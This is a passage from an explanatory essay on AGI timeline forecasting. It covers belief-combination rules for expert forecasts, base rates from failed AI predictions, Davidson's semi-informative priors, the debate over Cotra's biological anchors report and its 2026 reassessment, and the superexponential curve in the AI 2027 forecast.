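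2. Multiply the numbers on which they conflict and add the results: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.
3. Decide what to do with the conflict. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives (0.03, 0.68, 0.29), so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest by dividing by 0.71. That gives (0.042, 0.958, 0), so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

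Now suppose the experts gave the same percentages, but the remaining 85% and 80% stand for ignorance. The experts provide no evidence for the event only if both are ignorant, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. Belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, and Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against the event. Belief is about ten times as high as under Yager's rule in the first case, only because the remaining percentages mean something different. A newspaper that reported just "15%" and "20%" would omit that meaning.

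Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. AGI forecasters mostly rely on the same papers and benchmarks, so either rule would count much of the evidence twice. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between the experts' own numbers. In one of his examples, two experts' Beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06 combine to 0.078 under Dempster's rule and 0.052 under pooling.

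Lohn acknowledges that the methods can produce paradoxes. One that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous adapts easily to AGI. Suppose one forecaster is 99% certain that AGI will arrive before 2030, another is 99% certain that it will arrive after 2040, and each gives the 2030s the remaining 1%. The 2030s are the only period that neither has ruled out. Dempster's rule discards all the conflict and gives the 2030s 100%, although both forecasters consider arrival in that decade very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by treating nearly everything as ignorance.

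These methods don't make the experts any better informed. Lohn accepts that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as they are of probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the event. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 25% chance might answer 0.25 for and 0.75 against, or 0.001 and 0.003. A forecaster who gives the first answer thinks the evidence is nearly complete and mostly points to a later date. If the answer is 0.001 and 0.003, the forecaster knows almost nothing, and a government might do better to fund more research than to plan around the 25%.

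## Arguing from past predictions and base rates

Many people doubt short AGI timelines because researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and the predicted dates keep passing without them. They argue that any new prediction of "within ten years" should therefore be heavily discounted. People can make this argument without a theory of intelligence or an opinion about today's systems, which is much of its appeal.

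### The famous failures

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. He also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced that line to 1960, though people often date it to 1965. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing ever better machines by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of AI "within a generation". In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

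Muehlhauser read the original sources and found some of them weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. Simon also said that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving others face to face, so he may not have meant AGI. Minsky denied saying what Life quoted and later called the quotation "made up". The article was careless elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

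Experts were also less unanimous than the quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The largest group's prediction was not too early. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields. So the field has not always thought AGI was twenty years away, though some prominent researchers overpromised in its early years and their colleagues remembered it.

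### Counting the predictions

The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) labels dated forecasts "falsified" or "open". It has no category for forecasts that came true, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it. It also prints the Simon and Minsky quotations without mentioning the doubts about them. For scale, *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018.

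Even a complete list of expired AGI forecasts would contain only failures until AGI arrives, whether that is one year away or two hundred. In 1996, a list of expired forecasts of a computer chess champion would also have contained only failures, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion the next year.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked at how far ahead people predict AI, as well as whether they were right. Their database held 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support the claim,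 since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They then compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the others, found a similar spread of forecast lengths, and suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts, in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, found a flaw in this comparison. Suppose two people made forecasts in 1985, one for 20 years ahead and one for 50. By 2012 only the shorter forecast could have failed. Failed forecasts are therefore shorter than average even if forecasters' habits never change. If the failed forecasts nevertheless resemble the whole collection, habits probably did change, and later forecasters made fewer long predictions.

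It is fairer to compare predictions by when people made them. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the data, predictions made before and after 2000 seem to put AGI about the same number of years ahead, although six made before 1980 probably put it fewer years ahead. This gives some support to the idea that the predicted date moves back as time passes.

The people in the database are an unrepresentative sample, though. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts and found that 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to announce it. AI Impacts, in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, estimates that such biases shift publicly stated predictions earlier by less than a decade. That would be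 a modest correction, and it applies more to volunteered statements than to surveys.

Forecasters' habit of saying "twenty years" makes their forecasts uninformative, but it doesn't show that AGI is further away. Armstrong and Sotala therefore recommend much more uncertainty, not later dates. The habit can also make forecasts too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022 and found that the typical predicted date for a specific task had moved three years later in those six years. In 2022, the researchers still predicted that some tasks were years away, though ChatGPT would do them within months.

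The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early sceptic, did much better than he would have by applying a general discount to AI predictions. In 1965 he criticised the AI methods of the day, and Muehlhauser judges that he was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus had examined those methods, so a sceptic who wants to repeat his success has to examine today's.

### Turning "no AGI yet" into a probability

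The lack of AGI after decades of work is still evidence about timelines, whatever anyone predicted. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how strong that evidence is. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year this person hears how much work and computing went into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability they should now give to AGI arriving.

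Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the share of successes. After *n* years without AGI, it gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of AGI in the next year.

Davidson lets the number of imaginary failures vary. Call it *b*. With one imaginary success, the chance in the first year of trying is *f* = 1/(1 + *b*), so *b* = 1/*f* − 1. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). For the year after that it is (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2), and so on. When we multiply *m* of these fractions, nearly everything cancels and leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of AGI within the next *m* years is therefore:

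*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Counting from 1956 to the end of 2026 gives *n* = 70, and we can ask about the next ten years, so *m* = 10. With Laplace's *f* = 1/2, *b* is 1 and the answer is 10/81, or about 12%. With *f* = 1/300, Davidson's central choice, *b* is 299 and the answer is 10/379, or about 2.6%. (Someone who agrees with Brockman that AGI has arrived would reject the premise of 70 failures.)

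Laplace's rule of succession is hard to defend for AGI forecasts. It implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Merely counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

With the lower value, *f* = 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. The low forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, which amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about 300 years. A sceptic who relies on this method has to defend that assumption.

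### The choices behind the number

The same formula gives very different results for other starting chances and start dates. These are the chances of AGI in the ten years after 2026:

| Chance in the first year | Start in 5000 BC | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1% | 12% | 27% |
| 1/50 | 0.1% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

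Someone might start counting failures in 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, which makes earlier failures weak evidence. Someone else might start in 5000 BC because people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson thinks it misleading to give an ancient year the same weight as a modern one. When he weighted years by economic growth, all the years before 1956 counted as about 220 trials. This weighting would raise the 1/300 figure in the first column to about 1.7%.

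Davidson counts trials in years, but also in 1% increases in the total research done so far or in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Doubling the computing power then counts as about 70 trials, so a few years of fast growth can outweigh decades of slow progress. In 2021, his central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% counting years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computing power. He combined these, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%. He says he set the weights by intuition. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

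To choose *f*, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

- Technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggest 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tries to allow for the failures missing from the list.
- Ambitious technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 suggest a value below 1/100, since otherwise too many of them should arrive each decade.
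- Developments that transformed work and society suggest a value below 1/130, if there have been two.
- Notable mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, the rate at which mathematicians settle them each year.

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He finds the first class the most relevant, though its data are poor.

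A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's report, calls the method useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" that could have a probability. Davidson fairly answers that the formula is only a way of spreading belief over how long the work might take, so using it doesn't require believing that each year's research is a random trial. A more serious limitation is that the isolated person knows so little that they would give the same probability whether AI in 2026 could prove new theorems or still lost at draughts. Davidson offers the result as a starting point to adjust in light of such evidence, and there is now a great deal of it.

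### Reference class tennis

Davidson's method takes the outside view, which predicts a case from how similar cases turned out, while the inside view works from the details of the case itself. The outside view has had success in correcting optimistic plans. Students who plan to finish an essay ten days early tend to finish one day early, as they did last time, so their last essay is a better guide than their plan. Planners tend to overestimate demand for new railways by 51%, according to *The outside view*, and a database of past projects helps them correct their estimates.

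There is no database of past cases for AGI, and people disagree about what belongs in one. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, describes an argument over whether self-improving AI would transform the world. One disputant compared the idea to prophecies of a new age, which had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of farming and industry, after which economic growth sped up, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the origin of human design, which suggest that people who expect business as usual will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled the class they chose.

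Hanson thought this was unfair to him. In *Parsing The Parable* he said he had never called his outside view the only one or the best, and that inside views are typically about as valuable. He suggested the two of them compare how reliable their categories had been when others used them.

Steady technical trends are another popular reference class. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the exponential growth of computing to produce humanlike computers by around 2010. The growth continued, but humanlike computers had not arrived by then. Armstrong and Sotala object that such a trend can be used to predict when AI will arrive only if AI needs no new insights, because the timing of insights is much harder to predict than that of steady work. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

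In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, complains that people now use "outside view" for trends, expert surveys, intuition and even the feeling that an idea is too weird. He argues that these methods then benefit from the good reputation reference classes gained elsewhere. He accepts Davidson's four classes as genuine reference classes, but calls a comparison based on few cases and loose similarities an analogy.

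### What makes a reference class better

Forecasters who are free to choose a reference class can still forecast well. Tetlock's forecasters could find several classes for most political questions, and the best of them did well. But they learned within months whether they had chosen sensibly, and AGI forecasters don't get feedback that quickly.

Some reference classes are easier to defend than others. Yudkowsky's test is whether the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. Comparing a new student essay with earlier ones passes this test, but grouping AGI with farming and the steam engine does not. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model combination and adjustment*, looks for shared causes. By that standard, research programmes with a definite goal are a better class than bold prophecies, which may fail for reasons unrelated to engineering.

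Paul Thorn shows in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that using the most specific reference class gives the best accuracy under every proper scoring rule, provided the frequencies are known exactly. When the data on the narrow class are vague, forecasters must choose between a more specific class and more precise data. AGI forecasters face this choice because they have good figures for conjectures but almost none for attempts to build a mind.

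People can also test a reference class by checking its other implications. Davidson, for example, rejects values of *f* that imply transformative inventions in every decade. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson's pattern depends on the industrial revolution arriving roughly when it did, which many historians might attribute to luck. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seems to need only a market economy and no great catastrophe, so it is more robust, but we can't infer from it how many transistors AGI requires.

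Base-rate rules can also be scored on questions that resolve sooner. Alexander reports that on 56 questions about AI, Metaculus forecasters did much better than Laplace's rule, although their advantage was smaller than on other subjects. So at least over short periods, people who look at the details have information that a count of past failures leaves out.

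## How the biological anchors forecast was judged

A forecaster who finds a count of past failures too crude can instead estimate what it would take to build AGI and when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Critics attacked the report's method over the next two years. By 2026 there were enough data to check several of its inputs and see whether the critics had found the real mistake.

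Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which is not quite the same as AGI. The term meant software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Cotra gave such software a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### From brains to dates

Developers train a neural network by having it attempt a task an enormous number of times and adjusting it as it goes. Larger networks and longer attempts take more computation.

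Nobody knew how much a transformative system would need, so Cotra made six estimates by comparison with biology. These are her middle values, in basic arithmetic operations, assuming the methods of 2020:

| Comparison | What training is assumed to take | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Something like one person's learning up to adulthood | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with attempts lasting seconds | 10³¹ |
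| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with attempts lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with attempts lasting years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

For scale, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

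Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra divided 90% of her probability among the six estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then projected the growth of effective compute, the computation a developer can buy multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It grows when companies spend more, chips get cheaper or researchers find more efficient methods.

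The probability for a given year is the total weight on the estimates that a developer could afford by then. For example, if the largest affordable training run uses 10³² operations, only two of the six estimates, lifetime and short-horizon, count toward the total. Each estimate was a range, so the probability rises smoothly instead of in six jumps. The probability passes one half in 2052.

### "The trick that never works"

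Yudkowsky's reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need with that knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph only the first. The brain shows what evolution needed using its own methods, which he thinks is very little help in estimating what a design nobody has thought of yet would need.

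Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that a forecast based on computation sounds more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

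Yudkowsky's main historical example is Moravec's failed forecast of humanlike computers by about 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, which they did in 2008. But he had counted the computation needed to run a mind, not the much larger amount needed to train one, which became central to AI only after the field changed its methods. Yudkowsky expected more changes like that and thought they would make Cotra's numbers just as irrelevant.

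Yudkowsky also tested one of Cotra's inputs against history. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years. If that rate had held in the past, researchers should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with 2006 techniques and about fifty times as much computing power. He found this hard to believe, since in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers.

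Other parts of his case were weaker. He cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict AGI is thirty years away, which Cotra's report fit. He also suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4 without hitting the limit he suspected, though this was not a clean test of his guess, because developers have changed how they train and run their models as well as making them larger.

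### Does a critic owe a forecast?

Yudkowsky declined to give his own dates. He thinks naming particular years is harmful and fears that any number he stated would be worse than his intuitions. He admitted only that he behaves like someone whose median estimate is well before 2050.

In the dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks Yudkowsky how he can know that the brain comparison gives dates that are too late if he considers it irrelevant. Yudkowsky concedes the point. He then says that we can learn very little from the method and that, separately, he thinks the dates are too late.

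He can make the first claim without a rival forecast, just as an accountant can show that a company's valuation contains a mistake without knowing what the company is worth. But "too late" is a forecast, and people can credit its author only to the extent that it could have turned out wrong.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, charging that badly reasoned timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. In the discussion of the post, he called his 2021 critique clearly correct in retrospect. One reader doubted that Cotra's dates looked worse in hindsight than Yudkowsky's, which the reader had to reconstruct from hints. One hint was Yudkowsky's remark in December 2022 that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. On a generous reading, this suggests a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone.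 Yudkowsky answered that "I don't know" is better than a lot of wrong statements, though he granted that it was somewhat fair to ask a critic in which direction a forecast is wrong.

A critic can respectably answer "I don't know", but that doesn't much help a funder like Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how much to spend on preparing for AI and how soon. It had good reason to want a better forecast from Yudkowsky, but needing a forecast didn't justify trusting the one he had attacked.

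### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose. Cotra estimated when one very expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable. If someone finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives sooner, so the estimate is a soft upper bound and a new kind of AI would not refute it. The estimate would fail if the expensive route did not work at all. Yudkowsky thought that route probably wouldn't work, while Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would, given decades to improve it. This was arguably their real disagreement, and Karnofsky noted that little of Yudkowsky's essay was about it.

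Karnofsky also responded to the comparison with energy, saying he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more energy and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's energy use. He thought AI did have a record like this with computation. His case for the brain comparison therefore rested on an observed pattern, and he did not claim a theory of why brains and machines should need similar amounts of computation.

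In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky used the model to put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, though he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. His estimate for 2100 was two in three, and he could sympathise with one in three or with 90%. For 2036, he gave at least 10% and found more than 50% hard to defend. He conceded that the model treats computation as the only obstacle, ignoring problems such as finding suitable training data, and that almost certainly no one will build such an AI by the brute-force route.

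Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as an upper bound is a reasonable answer to people who thought AGI was centuries away, but it is less faithful to Cotra's text. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she considers treating her dates as too late by design, weighs this against errors in the other direction, and settles on "a rough central estimate". An upper bound also doesn't help in deciding how much sooner AI might come, which is where the forecast went wrong. Karnofsky accepted that the report was not an argument against short timelines held for other reasons. He set a 50% ceiling for 2036 partly because he felt that short timelines carry a burden of proof, and that ceiling is the part of his position that has held up worst.

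He had less success with Platt's law. To show that the model did not automatically produce thirty years, he pointed out that his own median was forty years away and that several people he knew had used the same report to reach fifteen or less. These examples refute the thirty-year rule, but they also show that the model's forecasts depend heavily on its users' judgment.

### Checking the inputs in 2026

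Alexander left the question open in 2022, subtitling his essay on the dispute "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". He returned to it in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He wrote that most discussion by then put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He wanted to know which part of the model had failed.

His figures come from a report card on Davidson's 2023 model, which kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some research speeds up the development of better AI. Its median was about ten years earlier than Cotra's. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes its main prediction as AI taking about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compares the model's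 inputs with measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation. Spending was hard to predict. A commenter in the 2025 discussion recalled that Cotra had expected a $1 billion training run in 2025, while superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. On that estimate, Cotra's forecast was too high by a factor of two or three, and spending had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2050.

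The large error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that better methods would make computation about 30% more effective each year, but Epoch put the gain at about 200%.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown, of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 researchers could do it with 44 times less, which Hernandez and Brown summarised as a halving every 16 months, or a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she chose slower rates. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and expected many readers to change it. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have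 already made most of the simple improvements, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch found, and a developer needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute, a factor of ten billion. (Starting from GPT-3, that would reach 10³³ operations, between Cotra's short- and medium-horizon estimates.) If algorithms multiply the value of computation by *a* each year, the wait in years is

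10 / log₁₀(3.6 × *a*)

If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and the wait is about 15 years. With the image study's figure of 1.68, the wait is just under 13 years, and with Epoch's 3.0 it is slightly less than 10. Cotra's adjustment to the study's figure accounts for about two of the five years' difference, and the gap between the study's figure and Epoch's accounts for the other three.

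Unlike an error in the amount of computation needed, an error in a growth rate compounds every year. At Cotra's growth rate, overestimating the computation needed tenfold delays the forecast date by only about a year and a half. Alexander therefore thinks the strange collection of biological comparisons did little harm. If he keeps only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days, the model's dates barely change. He admits that this may have been luck.

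### Method, critics or neither

Alexander concludes that the model was mostly right but that one bad input ruined its forecast. He writes that when Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030, in line with current opinion.

By Crox's account, the new growth figures moved the date of full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. He extrapolated the lower figure from his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox calls the change in growth rates uncontroversial and the change in the compute requirement debatable. He says the growth rates account for about half the shift, so the other half came from a new guess about how much computation AGI needs, which Yudkowsky had said nobody knew.

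The growth rate for algorithms may not have been the only one that was badly off. Crox says effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, against about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. If algorithms accounted for a factor of 1.3 in that 2.5, computation itself grew only about twofold a year in the model, when it was really growing four- or fivefold. Cotra's model would also have needed another fix, because she had capped the total gain from better algorithms. For the medium-horizon estimate the cap was a thousandfold, which progress at threefold a year would reach in little more than six years.

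The critics did not do much better at identifying the problem. Yudkowsky was right that the date deserved little trust, and probably right that it was too late. But he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander thinks that hasn't happened so far, since he counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a smaller change. Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a sound argument for earlier dates: if the current approach hadn't succeeded by the 2050s, people would have had decades to find a better one. Yudkowsky's point about the techniques of 2006 also concerned the input that proved wrong, but he used it to reject the whole calculation, not to suggest a faster rate.

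The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the model was mainly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander rejects this, but nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra took her forecast of algorithmic progress from a single paper on image classifiers and spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research made the most practical criticism. With two more years of data than Cotra, he guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also pointed out that using single values for important growth rates made her model overconfident. Entering a range for algorithmic progress would have raised the probability of early dates and shown which input most needed research.

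A commenter on Alexander's review suggested that Cotra may have chosen the date first, because it sounded reasonable, and would have adjusted something else to compensate if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, so she had little room to choose. But Cotra had mentioned a second one, from 2013, and decided not to examine it closely. The commenter also noted that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply that algorithms were improving faster. There were evidently several defensible ways to get an earlier date. A model with reasonable inputs can therefore still reflect the opinions of the people around its author, though this isn't evidence of bad faith.

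### Inputs or headline date?

The headline date is a poor test of Cotra's forecast. Transformative AI has not arrived by her definition, so nobody can score the forecast yet. Its arrival in 2030 would not discredit her either, because she gave that nearly a 10% chance. The inputs could be checked against evidence within five years, and doing so showed where to look for the mistake. Checking inputs can also expose a forecaster who gets the right date only because two errors cancel out.

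But Moravec would have passed this kind of check. His forecast of computing power was only two years off, and his forecast of AI still failed because he was wrong about how much computing power AI needed. The inputs that Crox and Alexander could compare with data were the ones Yudkowsky had agreed could go on a graph, or at least ones that researchers have since learned to measure. The amount of computing power AGI needs remains a guess until someone builds it. Alexander offers some indirect evidence. He notes that AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, so a horizon of seconds was evidently not enough for AGI. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. This evidence narrows Cotra's range but doesn't show that the brain was the right comparison.

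The corrected input is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that put algorithmic gains at about three- or fourfold a year. Some critics think Epoch's method overstates the gains by mixing up cheaper versions of existing models with better large ones, and Crox used 1.5-fold in his cautious scenario. By contrast, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that this result depends on a few inefficient models that were unusually easy to catch up with. In the calculation above, a 1.5-fold yearly gain gives a wait of almost 14 years and a 16-fold gain gives less than 6, so an error in the measurement used to correct Cotra's forecast could move the date by several years in either direction.

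## How the AI 2027 forecast was judged

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast that started from what AI could already do rather than from a guess about how much computation AGI needs, as Cotra's model had. It is a month-by-month story in which a leading laboratory automates its programming in March 2027 and builds a superintelligence later that year. Alexander wrote much of the text, and Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland were among the other authors. Almost a million people visited the website in its first weeks.

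*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the date by modelling when a laboratory would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the laboratory could run 30 copies of this AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

### From task lengths to a date

The main evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour, however long the AI takes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024, though the second figure came from only a few models.

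AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea back to Cotra's report. It also describes an observation by METR's researchers that people usually do better at a hard task if they have more time, but an AI working on a task beyond its horizon soon stops improving.

Lifland and Jurkovic ran a simulation many times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges. A run had these parts:

1. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025. This was the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.
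2. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months.
3. In 45% of Lifland's runs, every later doubling takes equally long. In another 45%, each takes 10% less time than the last, and in the remaining 10% each takes 10% more.
4. The horizon grows until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's middle estimate was ten years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
5. The laboratory needs about four more months to make the AI fast and cheap enough. On the other hand, its internal models are about a month ahead of its public ones.
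6. AI speeds up AI research along the way, by a factor that grows from about 1.1 to 8.5 in Lifland's estimate. This shortens the whole process.

Both forecasters' medians were in 2027. They also built a more complicated model, which started with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for abilities those tasks don't test, such as working in very large codebases. Its medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for a group from the forecasting company FutureSearch. After allowing for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics, the three gave 2030, 2028 and 2033.

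### A curve that reaches infinity

The most disputed input was the growth curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters call it superexponential, meaning faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the number of months needed for *n* doublings is

*T*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = *T*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

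With *r* = 0.9, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total never exceeds *T*/(1 − *r*), which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028. These are the waits for different requirements, leaving out the help that AI gives to research:

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if doublings take equally long | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
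|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | just under 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, raising the requirement from ten years of work to a trillion adds only eight months.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model, focusing on this curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had justified the curve partly on the grounds that horizons had recently grown faster and that going from one-month to two-month tasks seemed easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also mentioned that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon, but were unsure how much this mattered.

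titotal replied that the recent growth could be a temporary blip or a new steady rate. An amateur can sometimes do a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes experience, and AI has fewer examples of long jobs to learn from. titotal also rejected an argument about release delays. If laboratories used to wait seven months before releasing a model and now wait one, quicker releases explain some of the apparent acceleration, so the real trend is slower. Lifland withdrew that argument.

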